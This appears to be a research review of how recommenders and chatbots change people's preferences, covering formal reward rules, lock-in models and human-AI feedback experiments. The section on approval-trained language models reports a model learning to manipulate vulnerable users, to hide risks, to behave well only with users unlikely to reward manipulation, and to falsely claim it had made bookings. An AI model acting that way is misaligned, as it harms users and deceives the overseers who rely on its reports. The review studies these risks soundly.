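S is the set of situations, A is the set of actions, and Θ is the set of "cognitive states" the person could be in. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how the person judges the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. T gives the probability of each next situation and next cognitive state, given the current ones and the system's action, so an action can change the person as well as the world. R_θ is the score that a person in state θ gives to a step.

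Each cognitive state scores every possible step, including steps the person would live through in a different state. Someone who is sober can have a view about what a friend should do if she later gets drunk and asks for her car keys. A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximizes the total that θ would give:

expected value of Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The problem is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal for every cognitive state the person could reach. Changing preferences don't always cause this, since a person's earlier and later selves may agree about what the system should do. When they disagree, the designer has to choose whose scores to use, because the model doesn't specify this.

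### Bob and the conspiracy content

The paper's main example is Bob, who can be in one of two states. At each step, the system can show him conspiracy content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him in his natural state or returns him to it. His two selves score the actions as follows:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | +10 | −100 |
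| Influenced Bob | −100 | +100 |

Natural Bob doesn't want the content even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist, and influenced Bob would want it even if he were to stop being one. Over ten steps, starting from natural Bob, the totals are:

| | Scored by natural Bob | Scored by influenced Bob | Each step scored by Bob as he is then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always do nothing | +100 | −1,000 | +100 |
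| Always show the content | −1,000 | +1,000 | +800 |

Natural Bob and influenced Bob each endorse the policy that suits them and reject the other policy, so the problem is normatively ambiguous. This is the alternative coherent systems objection applied to a single person. Natural Bob fits with a system that leaves him alone, and influenced Bob fits with a system that keeps feeding him conspiracies. As in the tango and bluegrass example, we can't tell from Bob's satisfaction which pairing is better.

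Most readers will side with natural Bob. In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. Her AI trainer can nudge her to work out, which leaves her energized, or do nothing. Tired Diana gives a nudge −100 and energized Diana gives it +100. All the scores and the effects of the actions are the same as in Bob's case, but many people would now side with the influenced self. Others would think the trainer should respect Diana's wish to be left alone.

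Carroll and colleagues imagine a system that may face either Bob's situation or Diana's. The two are mathematically identical, so any general rule that uses only the scores and transitions would treat them alike. If the right answer is to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, such a rule would get one of them wrong. Our different verdicts must come from something outside the model, probably that conspiracy theories tend to be false and exercise tends to be good for people. Facts like these could serve as an external anchor, because they don't depend on what the system has done to Bob or Diana.

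One could reply that the model is incomplete and that the scores should include everything relevant. Carroll and colleagues accept that the argument partly relies on this incompleteness, but doubt that anyone could collect all the relevant information from people as scores.

### Why maximizing satisfaction favours influence

The last column of the ten-step table uses what the paper calls real-time reward, in which the person scores each step as he is when it happens. Showing the content costs 100 at the first step, when natural Bob is still the judge, and then gains 100 at every later step. Over H steps:

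always show the content: −100 + 100 × (H − 1)

always do nothing: 10 × H

Doing nothing scores higher than influence over two steps (20 to 0), but influence scores higher over three (100 to 30), and its lead keeps growing as more steps are added. A recommender trained for long-term engagement works in much the same way, because each click reflects the user's preferences at the time.

A theorem in the paper extends this beyond Bob to a person with two possible cognitive states who can't return to the first after leaving it. If the changed person would give a higher long-run average score than the system could ever get from the unchanged one, maximizing real-time reward favours the change once the horizon is long enough.

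Real-time reward depends on how extreme each self's scores are, and there is no obvious place to set the limit. A defender might say that natural Bob should score the first step at −1,000 or lower if becoming a conspiracy theorist would really be so bad for him. But influenced Bob could then raise his own scores, and natural Bob could lower his again. Adding the scores also assumes that a point from one self is worth the same as a point from the other, which philosophers and economists dispute.

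Real-time reward can even override a unanimous verdict. In another of the paper's examples, a person's first self gives inaction 5 and influence 0, while the changed self gives them 25 and 20. Both selves would always prefer inaction. But over ten steps, constant inaction scores 50, whereas influencing the person until the last step scores 185:

0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185

The system gains because the changed self gives higher scores to everything.

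Shortening the horizon removes some of these incentives, but it can also hide the harmful effects of influence. A system that looks only one step ahead counts the click that clickbait gets now but ignores how it makes the user distrust later recommendations. It can also be hard to tell whether a system is short-sighted. Suppose a video site always recommends the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session and repeatedly retrains on the results. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions become accurate enough, this approaches the policy that long-horizon training would produce, even though the system never plans ahead.

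### Why initial preferences can trap people

The obvious alternative is to score everything by the person's initial preferences. If Bob starts in his natural state, the system then leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns what he wants, its best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy content. If he somehow returned to his natural state, the system would make him a conspiracy theorist again, whatever he then said he wanted. The paper calls this reward lock-in, adapting the idea of a society's values becoming locked in. A later model in this report examines that idea with many people and one adviser.

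Periodically relearning Bob's preferences might not help, because once he is locked in, he would ask for more of the same and the new data would confirm the old policy. The paper's more ordinary example is Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learns what he wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns when he would otherwise have begun to question them.

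A person's initial preferences can also give a system a reason to change that person. In one example, Derek most wants to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he becomes a poet, he dislikes the life. The best policy according to his initial preferences is to get him into poetry and keep him there, even though his later self would score every step at −10.

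### Eight rules and how each fails

The paper compares these two rules with six others. The third column gives each rule's verdict if Bob starts in his natural state.

| Rule | Whose preferences score a step | Effect on Bob | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that moment | Influences him | Rewards turning people into easier judges |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Influences him | Ignores all earlier objections, so influence can pay even over one step |
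| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leaves him alone | Locks in whatever came first, and pushes Derek into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had by then without the system | Leaves him alone | Can't aim for anything better than the natural course, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that moment, provided preferences develop as they would without the system | Leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |
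| Myopic reward | The person's at that moment, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Allows clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Someone has to know which preferences are correct |
| ParetoUD | All the preferences the person could reach | Leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |

ParetoUD is the most cautious attempt to permit good influence. It first requires a policy to be unambiguously desirable, meaning that every reachable self considers it at least as good as having no system:

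expected total under the policy ≥ expected total under inaction, for every θ

Among the policies that pass, it selects one that can't be improved for any self without making another worse off. In the paper's example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher. The undecided self, the cook and the teacher agree that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career. It has no basis for choosing between them, just as Nora's contentment gave no basis for choosing folk over techno.

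This rule protects Bob by giving each self a veto. But it also requires Diana's trainer to do nothing, because Diana objects to every nudge when she is tired, so she spends the evening on the couch.

The veto has another weakness as a safeguard against coherent value drift, because only selves that the person could become can use it. If all of them shared a mistaken value, they could unanimously approve a policy that entrenched it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that people may aspire to states they cannot reach, and that including those states would require more moral judgments about which ones to count.

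These examples prove that each rule can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice. Carroll and colleagues chose the scores themselves and say that readers may disagree with their verdicts on particular policies. A rule that fails for Derek might still work well enough for a music service. The comparison between Bob and Diana is the stronger result because no adjustment to the scoring rule can avoid it.

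### Past selves, future selves and sour grapes

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) raises a problem about past and future desires. Suppose a man who once wanted to be a poet no longer does. Few people would say that his old ambition obliges him to write. But many would say that he should save for his old age, and so take account of desires he doesn't have yet. If those desires count because they will be his, it isn't obvious why the desires he used to have shouldn't count too.

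One answer is to give every period of a life equal standing. According to Carroll and colleagues, Parfit rejected this timeless view as impractical for people because we always evaluate our lives from a particular time. An AI assistant isn't living Derek's life, so it could in principle consider all of his selves at once, but it would still need to decide how much weight to give each one, and Parfit's argument doesn't settle that.

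In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) tries to give a workable way to weigh the values a person holds at different times. He wrote the book after a long time deciding whether to adopt a child, as he explains in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*. His current values might favour staying child-free, while the values he would have as a parent might favour adopting. He proposes that someone in this position should reason as a collective of their past, present and future selves, using a weighted average of those selves' values.

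A simplified version for Bob gives natural Bob a weight of w and influenced Bob a weight of 1 − w. Over ten steps, doing nothing is better if:

100w − 1,000 × (1 − w) > −1,000w + 1,000 × (1 − w)

This holds when natural Bob's weight, w, is greater than about 0.65. Diana's scores give the same threshold. Anyone who wants to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana must therefore weight Bob's selves differently from Diana's, and needs a reason from outside the scores.

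Carroll and colleagues consider Pettigrew's proposal a significant step forward, but they ask how anyone would choose the weights in practice. They also note that a person who reconsiders the weights at each decision could end up with inconsistent plans. Applying the proposal to AI raises a further difficulty, because a company that sets the weights for its users lacks whatever authority Pettigrew had in deciding about his own life. The company may also profit from giving more weight to the selves who use its product most.

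Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is about how preferences form. Elster calls a preference adaptive when it adjusts to what is available without the person intending it, as when the fox in the fable decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour. A feed could produce a similar change if it stopped showing a listener opera and she gradually stopped missing it. Her contentment would then be poor evidence that the feed suits her, because the lack of opera produced it. But adaptation isn't always a mistake. A person who stops longing for a career that was never possible may be better off, and may be glad of the change on reflection.

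Judging preference changes by what people want on reflection also has a limit. The economist David George proposed using second-order preferences, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes. As Carroll and colleagues describe his theory, this works as long as second-order preferences don't change along with first-order ones. In coherent value drift they would change together, so the method would fail where it is most needed.

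### Judging the process of change

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul have discussed when it is legitimate to nudge people, or steer their choices without forcing them. One test is whether people judge afterwards that the nudge made them better off. Paul and Sunstein noticed that a person may approve of a nudge only because it changed her values, a problem Pettigrew takes up in *Nudging for Changing Selves*. Influenced Bob would easily pass the first test. Pettigrew's stricter condition requires the person to approve both before and after the nudge. ParetoUD extends that idea to long series of actions and to every self the person could become.

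Both tests still rely on people's verdicts. A process standard is instead based on how their preferences changed, so it can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. If the system showed Bob false claims and hid the corrections, it bypassed his ability to judge them. Diana learned what a workout feels like by having one, and she could have refused. Someone can check these facts about what the system did without first deciding which self has the better values.

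Kanwal and Tran propose that designers regulate how AI systems influence the way preferences develop, instead of treating preferences as fixed targets. In their view, a person's values should stay coherent as they develop, and the person should endorse them on reflection. They also want the process to be grounded in knowledge, limit manipulation, and leave people with more power to act under uncertainty. They don't regard all shaping of preferences as suspect, since schools try to teach fairness and public health campaigns try to make smoking less attractive.

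The conditions on knowledge and manipulation are more useful against a self-confirming outlook than coherence and endorsement, which don't help because influenced Bob has both. An auditor could check whether a feed contained false claims, whether opposing arguments were visible, and whether users could easily leave. If the operator kept records, the auditor could do this even after users had come to approve of the feed.

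This only partly avoids the circularity, because people have to decide which processes are legitimate, and that judgment can drift too. A society used to personalized persuasion might come to see it as ordinary education rather than manipulation. Writing the standard down in advance would guard against this, but it would also lock in any mistakes in the standard, just as using initial reward locks in mistakes in people's initial preferences. Even a good process can leave a moral error in place if everyone involved shares it, since they could discuss it honestly, with full information and no pressure, and still keep it.

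The process standard works best when the disputed change depends on facts. An auditor can show that a viewer came to support longer prison sentences because her feed misrepresented the crime rate. It is harder to say what would count as misrepresentation when the claim is that loyalty matters more than fairness. But the standard can still rule out some ways of reaching a moral view, such as through lies and hidden arguments, without settling whether the view is right.

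### Language models trained on approval

The same problem arises for chatbots. Developers commonly train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's responses and training favours the kind they prefer. Carroll and colleagues point out that these people judge a response after reading it, which resembles final reward. A response that flatters or misleads them into approval can score as well as one that deserves approval.

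In an early experiment, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small, safety-trained language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement, and to claim that it had made bookings when the booking tool had failed.

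The test closest to Bob's case involved users who were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying cigarettes. In the simulation, those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to earn better ratings by leaving out the risks, which made users more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic.

In another test, only 2 percent of users responded well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify them and behaved properly with almost everyone else, so an average over all users could have hidden the problem. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, often showed no deterioration. But the researchers had written signs of gullibility into the vulnerable users' descriptions, so vulnerable people may be harder to identify in practice.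 The experiment shows that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation when some users reward it, but not how many real users do.

More recent work has focused on sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarizes research in which 11 models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48 percent of cases. That research also found that the preference data used in training rewards socially sycophantic answers. The title of *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) attributes at least some of the sycophancy to RLHF. But *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* notes that one earlier study found sycophancy in models before RLHF, and that a later check on OpenAI's models did not reproduce this result.

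Sycophancy is weaker evidence of an induced preference shift than it may seem, because a model can agree with people without changing them. It is better evidence that models can give people false confirmation of views they already hold. Two people on opposite sides of a quarrel could each describe it to the same model and come away believing that an independent adviser had agreed with them.

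## The lock-in model: one adviser that learns from everyone it advises

A chatbot that millions of people consult can pass on what it learns from each of them to all the others. Qiu, He and colleagues argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) that this exchange will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs. They define lock-in as a state in which a set of beliefs or values is dominant and persistent and its alternatives have faded. This kind of lock-in would trap everyone who uses the system, not just one person as in the previous section's reward lock-in. The paper supports the hypothesis with a mathematical model, a simulation and an analysis of real ChatGPT conversations.

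### Counting the same belief twice

Suppose 100 people and a language model all want to know the length of a field. Each of them measures it repeatedly, with random errors. A person's private estimate is the average of her own measurements. Her overall belief also takes the language model's opinion into account. In every round, the language model reads everyone's overall beliefs, combines them with its own measurements and broadcasts the result. The people don't talk to one another.

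Each belief has a confidence, defined as the reciprocal of its variance. To combine two beliefs, people average them, weighted by confidence, and add the confidences. This is correct if the two beliefs rest on separate evidence, but here they don't. The broadcast already contains what each person told the language model, including whatever she took from earlier broadcasts. People still treat the broadcast as independent evidence, and the language model treats their reports the same way.

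Two weights describe how much each side trusts the other. The language model multiplies each person's confidence by λ₁, and each person multiplies the language model's confidence by λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting the other side as much as oneself. If N is the number of people plus the language model, lock-in to a false belief occurs when:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

In the example N is 101. If both weights are 0.1, each of the 100 people passes on a tenth of her confidence, so the language model receives ten times the confidence of one person. Each person then accepts a tenth of that, which is as much as she had to begin with:

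100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1

This is exactly at the threshold. The group still converges on the truth, but it becomes overconfident. With slightly higher weights, old confidence comes back larger than it left. Leaving out the language model's own measurements, and letting people measure once per round trip:

new confidence = own evidence so far + (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ × old confidence

With weights of 0.09, the multiplier is 0.81, and a person's own measurements supply 30 percent of her confidence after 10 round trips and 21 percent after 50. With weights of 0.11, the multiplier is 1.21, and her measurements supply 9 percent after 10 round trips and about 0.01 percent after 50, so they have almost no effect on what she believes by then, even though she is still measuring the field.

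### How wrong the locked-in belief is

Qiu and colleagues' theorem is evidently about the overall belief failing to reach the truth, since their proof in the appendix uses the error in that belief. As printed, the theorem is about people's private estimates instead. They can't mean that, because a private estimate is an average of independent, unbiased measurements, so it reaches the truth whatever the language model broadcasts.

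"False" also means only that the belief is not exactly right. With 101 participants and weights of 0.11, the equations give a typical final error of about 3% of the typical error of one measurement. If a single measurement is usually off by 10 centimetres, the group settles about 3 millimetres from the truth. Someone who ignored the language model would need more than a thousand measurements to do better. The group gets this close because it pools many independent measurements, whose errors mostly cancel out before it stops responding to new evidence.

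The more serious problem is that the group can no longer correct itself. The early measurements largely fix the result, so a second run would settle on a slightly different length, and nobody in either run would have reason to doubt their group's answer. If the field's boundary later moved, people would keep reporting the old length with great confidence. The model also leaves out errors that people share. If everyone had started with the same badly stretched tape measure, pooling their measurements would not have cancelled the error, and switching to a good tape after lock-in would hardly help.

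Lock-in is permanent only if trust stays above the threshold. If both weights fall from 0.11 to 0.09 after 50 round trips, the old confidence then shrinks by 19 percent per round trip, and after about 33 more round trips it counts for less than the rest of what people believe. Real people might well lose trust in an adviser that keeps contradicting what they can see, so facts from outside could break the loop. But in the model, trust does not respond to facts, and new measurements arrive in every round without making any difference. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking, and abilities that language models acquire without learning from people, could also work against lock-in, but they leave open how strong these forces are.

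### Does trust fall as the group grows?

With a million users, weights of only 0.001 would reach the threshold. In a footnote, Qiu and colleagues warn against concluding that large populations cross it easily, because people tend to give less weight to each opinion in a large group. They suggest that a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a private conversation with five friends.

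A lot also depends on how the adviser combines what it hears. In the example it adds up everyone's discounted confidence, so more users always make it more confident. If it averaged their confidence instead, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1), and the condition for lock-in would become:

λ₂ > 1

Lock-in would then require people to trust the adviser more than themselves, no matter how many people it advised. It isn't obvious whether training a chatbot on human data is more like adding or averaging, and the paper doesn't estimate either weight for a real chatbot. The model shows how lock-in could happen, but we can't use it to judge whether any existing system is near the threshold.

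A developer could in principle break the loop by subtracting the language model's earlier influence from each person's report, so that the model pools only what people observed for themselves. Users can't do this by discounting their own contributions, because the broadcast also contains what everybody else took from earlier broadcasts. But the developer would have to estimate how much the model had influenced each person, which is the same problem Carroll and colleagues faced with recommenders.

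The model also assumes that the field has a true length. If a moral question has no true answer, a group can't be wrong about it in this sense, though it could still lose its alternatives and stop responding to reasons.

### One hundred simulated debaters

Qiu and colleagues next replaced the measurements with opinions. They used GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model from OpenAI, to play both 100 people and the "authority" those people consulted. The four debate topics came from the Reddit forum Change My View and included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her ideals by not retiring.

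In each round, the authority read the group's beliefs and gave an opinion. The simulated people then updated their own beliefs based on their assigned level of trust in the authority, and stated them in fewer than ten words. A larger language model scored every belief from 0 to 1, with an extreme position at each end.

On the Ginsburg question, beliefs began in two opposed clusters with an average near 0.5. After 200 rounds, nearly everyone was close to 0.9, meaning they defended her decision. The groups converged near 0.1 or 0.9 on all four topics, and this held in eight runs. On population decline, some simulated people switched sides.

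The instructions may explain some of this. They described the authority as an expert and required everyone to take an "unambiguous stance", which would push beliefs toward the ends of the scale. The same language model also played every part, so the group may have drifted toward the model's existing leanings instead of amplifying its own early opinions. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing the results with runs in which the authority could not see the group's beliefs.

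An earlier version shows how easily a simulation's design can produce lock-in. Simulated users asked a tutor questions and then updated a shared list of 100 statements. In two of three runs, the list collapsed onto a single topic, research integrity in one and the thalamus (a part of the brain) in the other. When Qiu and colleagues removed the 100-item limit, the lock-in disappeared. They concluded that the limit was the main cause and abandoned this version, but reported it in the appendix.

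### A year of ChatGPT conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for lock-in among real users in WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had on a website offering access to ChatGPT. The data cover about a year, with a four-month gap for GPT-4. They extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Their main analysis used the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

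They measured diversity by picking two concepts at random and finding the smallest branch that contains both:

diversity = (log T − log of the average of T/B) / log T

T is the number of concepts in the whole tree, and B is the number on that branch. In a tree of a million concepts, diversity is 1 if the two concepts always meet only at the root, because B is then also a million. Diversity is 0.5 if they always meet on a branch of 1,000 concepts, and 0 if they are always the same concept.

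Overall, the diversity of value-related concepts fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5, and both trends were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have moved some kinds of work from one version to the other, but say this wouldn't explain such a large difference in value-related concepts. Diversity also increased with use among lighter users, perhaps because they were still discovering what the chatbot could do or because dissatisfied users had left.

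The stronger evidence comes from the dates when the website switched to a new version of GPT. The researchers fitted one curve to the data before each switch and another to the data after it, then tested whether the slope changed suddenly at that date. This method, called a regression kink design, assumes that other influences change smoothly, so a sudden bend suggests an effect of the new version. On the main measure, the trend in diversity bent significantly downward at all three switches they could test. The abstract calls these changes "sudden but sustained drops", but the test detects a change in the trend, which can happen without an immediate drop. On another measure, the variety of topics, the trend bent upward at one of the three switches, though not significantly (p = 0.06).

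The paper shows the size of these bends only in charts. A separate analysis of the most active 1 percent of users gives some idea of how large the effect was. It compared each person's conversations before and after version changes, adjusting for date, language and other characteristics. All six measures fell with each new version, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. Those two were about 0.1 on what appears to be a scale of standard deviations. The main measure fell by 106 on a scale of its own (p = 0.07), which is also small compared with the variation that remained after the adjustments:

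106 / √(746,000 + 185,000) ≈ 0.11 standard deviations

Even a clear bend would not show that the feedback loop was responsible. A new version differs from the old one in many ways, and people may use it for different things because it is better at coding or more reluctant to discuss politics. The hypothesis requires that the new version learned from people whom earlier versions had influenced, and the analysis doesn't separate this from other differences between versions. The concepts also come from what people asked about, and people can ask about fewer subjects without coming to agree on them.

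Qiu and colleagues describe the results as early-stage evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. In a workshop abstract, they also say they began the study after seeing diversity fall in ChatGPT usage data. If they then tested the idea on the same data, the test isn't fully independent. A test on a different set of conversations would be more convincing, and a randomized experiment would be better still.

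### People who learn from a biased algorithm

Experiments with people have tested parts of the loop. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked 50 participants to look briefly at groups of 12 faces and decide whether each group was on average more sad or more happy. Half the groups were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53 percent of the time.

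The researchers then trained an image-recognition algorithm on these answers, and it chose "more sad" 65 percent of the time. The participants' answers were inconsistent, so guessing the more common answer helped the algorithm predict them. When the researchers trained it on correct answers with a slight bias toward "more sad", it reproduced the bias without increasing it. When they added the same bias to random answers, it called every group of faces "more sad".

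A new set of participants judged the faces first and then saw the algorithm's answer. They chose "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time before they had seen any of the algorithm's answers, and 61.4 percent of the time in the last block of trials. They made these choices before seeing its answer to the same faces, so they had learned its bias and were not merely copying it.

The same chain with people in place of the algorithm did not increase the bias. Part of the difference came from the algorithm's more consistent bias and part from what people believed about it. When the researchers presented the algorithm as another person, participants still became biased, but less so, reaching 55.3 percent in the last block. Participants changed their answer in 33 percent of disagreements with the algorithm, compared with 11 percent of those with a person.

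These results give some support to the lock-in model's assumption that people trust an AI adviser, at least for a difficult visual task. The model's adviser faithfully summarises what people believe, whereas the algorithm in the experiment exaggerated a small shared bias. An adviser that exaggerates could push a group further from the truth than the few millimetres in the field example, a danger the model leaves out.

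Glickman and Sharot did not retrain the algorithm on the people it had influenced, so they tested one pass through the feedback loop. They also didn't test whether the bias lasted. The same kind of learning can help people. In another task, participants estimated what share of dots was moving to the right, and an accurate algorithm made their own estimates more accurate. A biased algorithm influenced participants as strongly as the accurate one, but they thought it had influenced them less.

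A third experiment came closer to social beliefs. The image generator Stable Diffusion showed white men in 85 percent of its pictures of financial managers. After seeing these pictures, participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 38 percent of trials, up from 32 percent. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase. Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) followed up the question with generative AI in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*.

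### One shared adviser or many personal ones

The evidence from recommenders doesn't carry over directly to chatbots. A recommender usually models each user separately, so it can lead people to different tastes, whereas developers train a chatbot mostly on data pooled from all its users, so it may make them more alike. Qiu and colleagues make this distinction, but they argue that personalizing chatbots would merely replace one large echo chamber with many small ones.

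Their own threshold suggests that the change would matter more than that. With one person and one adviser, N is 2, so lock-in requires:

λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With only one user, the model crosses the lock-in threshold only if at least one side trusts the other more than itself. With both trust weights at 0.11, a group of 100 people is above the threshold, but a single user's belief returns from the adviser at about 1 percent of its original strength.

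A personal chatbot can still entrench a belief by selecting evidence that fits it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) argues mathematically that even a perfectly rational person becomes more confident, without getting closer to the truth, if a chatbot draws its examples from the person's own hypothesis. In its experiment, participants tried to discover a rule behind sets of numbers. Those using an ordinary GPT model became more confident by an average of 5.4 points over three rounds, a small effect. Number sets drawn at random from the true rule instead showed people examples they didn't expect.

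This would make each user more confident in a different view, and the users could still find out that they disagree by talking to one another. But a chatbot's agreement with its users may also build the trust that collective lock-in requires. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarizes research by Cheng and colleagues (2026) in which flattering answers made people trust and depend on chatbots more. The same chatbot could agree with each user about a personal quarrel while giving everyone the same answer on subjects where they have no firm opinion.

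Some evidence suggests that shared language models make people's work more alike. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) cites one experiment in which ChatGPT made individual stories more creative but reduced variety across the group, and another in which brainstorming with a language model narrowed the range of ideas. Neither experiment included retraining. According to *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026), the full loop, in which people's more uniform output becomes training data for the same systems, remains unstudied. That assessment is more cautious than Qiu and colleagues' claim to have found the first real-world evidence of such a loop, and it seems fairer because the WildChat results have many other possible explanations.

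Mixed groups of people and AI systems may preserve diversity better than groups of AI systems alone. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) runs parallel worlds, as Music Lab did, but with language models making the choices. It also cites an experiment in which networks of AI systems rewriting stories lost diversity, while networks that included people kept a better balance between creativity and diversity. This is a reason to be cautious about simulations in which a language model plays every participant.

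Two newer models include factors that could weaken the loop. In *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026), developers train each new AI system on a mixture of older data and current social content, which earlier systems may have distorted. The loop weakens when older data makes up a larger share of the mixture or when people in the network check facts more. Older data would not help with an error it already contained.

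Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, ask whose evidence survives the pooling. Each person in their model receives one piece of evidence at the start and none afterwards. People then repeatedly average their beliefs with those of their contacts and with the output of an AI system, which keeps updating on what people believe:

new output = ρ × old output + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of people's beliefs

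Everyone eventually agrees, with or without the AI system. The best possible consensus is the plain average of all the original evidence, and the model measures how far the actual consensus is from that average.

Suppose society consists of a majority and a minority who mostly talk among themselves. The majority's evidence already counts for too much, and an AI system trained mainly on the majority makes this worse. If the majority is twice as large as the minority, the AI system is certain to do harm once the majority's share of the training weight exceeds 80 percent:

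2² / (2² + 1) = 0.8

Giving the minority extra weight helps only when the groups are moderately segregated. It overcorrects when they mix freely and fails when they hardly mix at all.

Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that if the AI system updates too quickly, practically no choice of training weights improves on ordinary conversation across the whole range of societies they consider. Some choices do if it updates slowly enough. The proof assumes that the range includes very strongly segregated societies, although they say this condition isn't strictly necessary.

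They also compare one global AI system with several local ones, each trained on the group that knows most about a particular topic. Local systems bring people closer to the truth on every topic than no AI does, and replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse on at least one topic. But the model favors local systems by assuming that developers know which group is well informed and that this group relies on its own system more than outsiders do.

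## What the cases share, and whether they scale to a society's morals

Each of the eight cases answers only some of the five questions about Nora's year. In the table, "shown" means a controlled experiment with real people found the effect, and "suggested" means the evidence covers only part of the question or allows another explanation. "Assumed" means researchers built the effect into a model or derived it from what they had built in. The fifth question, about depth and width, has two columns.

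| Case | Caused a shift | Lasts | Confirms itself | Equally endorsed alternative | Reaches moral values | Moves people the same way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music Lab | Shown | Not tested | Shown | Suggested | Not tested | Shown |
| Two models of changing taste | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Not tested | Not tested |
| X feed experiment | Shown | Suggested | Suggested | Not tested | Not tested | Suggested |
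| Facebook, YouTube and reranked feeds | Shown | Suggested | Suggested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Moral outrage on Twitter | Suggested | Suggested | Suggested | Not tested | Suggested | Not tested |
| Penalties tested on simulated users | Assumed | Not tested | Assumed | Assumed | Not tested | Assumed |
| Eight rules for changing preferences | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Not tested | Not tested |
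| Lock-in model | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Not tested | Assumed |

No single case shows all five. Music Lab comes closest, particularly in the experiment where Salganik and Watts inverted the chart, but each visitor came only once, and nobody asked visitors whether they endorsed their world's chart.

None of the experiments shows that a changed preference outlasted the recommender. Only the research on outrage measured moral judgments, and most of that research did not involve a recommender. The models assume most of what the experiments do not show. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, for example, the listener's new taste for tango lasts because nothing else in the model can change it.

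Results from one row can't fill the gaps in another, because they concern different things. In Music Lab, download shares varied between worlds, while on X the clearest lasting effect was on which accounts users followed. Nobody has yet found a single preference that could have turned out differently, lasted, and kept confirming itself.

### The argument for scaling up

The argument that similar processes could carry a whole society to a mistaken moral outlook has five premises:

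1. Recommenders and AI advisers change some of what people think and want.
2. The changes last, or new ones arrive faster than old ones fade.
3. The changes reach moral values as well as tastes and opinions.
4. They move most of a society in the same direction.
5. No other influence corrects the result if it is mistaken.

If all five premises hold, a society and its AI systems could settle on values that fit together whether or not they are right. The argument depends on every premise, so it is no stronger than the least probable one. The premises are not independent, because a single adviser that everyone trusted would make both the fourth and the fifth more likely.

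The experiments support the first premise. The effects are small, and several large studies found no change in attitudes, but the premise requires only some changes. The other premises need more evidence.

### Whether small effects add up

Switching on X's algorithm moved opinions by 0.12 standard deviations in seven weeks. If the same shift happened every seven weeks, it would come to almost nine standard deviations in ten years, which is absurd, so the effect must level off or fade. Suppose instead that a feed pushes people a little each year, and that a fixed share of the accumulated shift fades each year:

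long-run shift = yearly push / share that fades each year

A yearly push of 0.02 standard deviations produces a shift that settles at 0.04 if half of it fades each year and at 0.4 if only 5 percent does. Experiments have measured the push much better than the fading, so we have little evidence about which figure is closer to the truth.

New generations could make the total shift larger. When people's views fade back, they return to a reference point such as their earlier views, but people born after the change have known only the shifted norm. Suppose 5 percent of the accumulated shift fades each year, and every 25 years a new generation takes the norm it inherits as its starting point. Each generation then moves 0.29 standard deviations, so the society moves 0.87 in 75 years. It would have moved only 0.39 if everyone had kept returning to the original norm.

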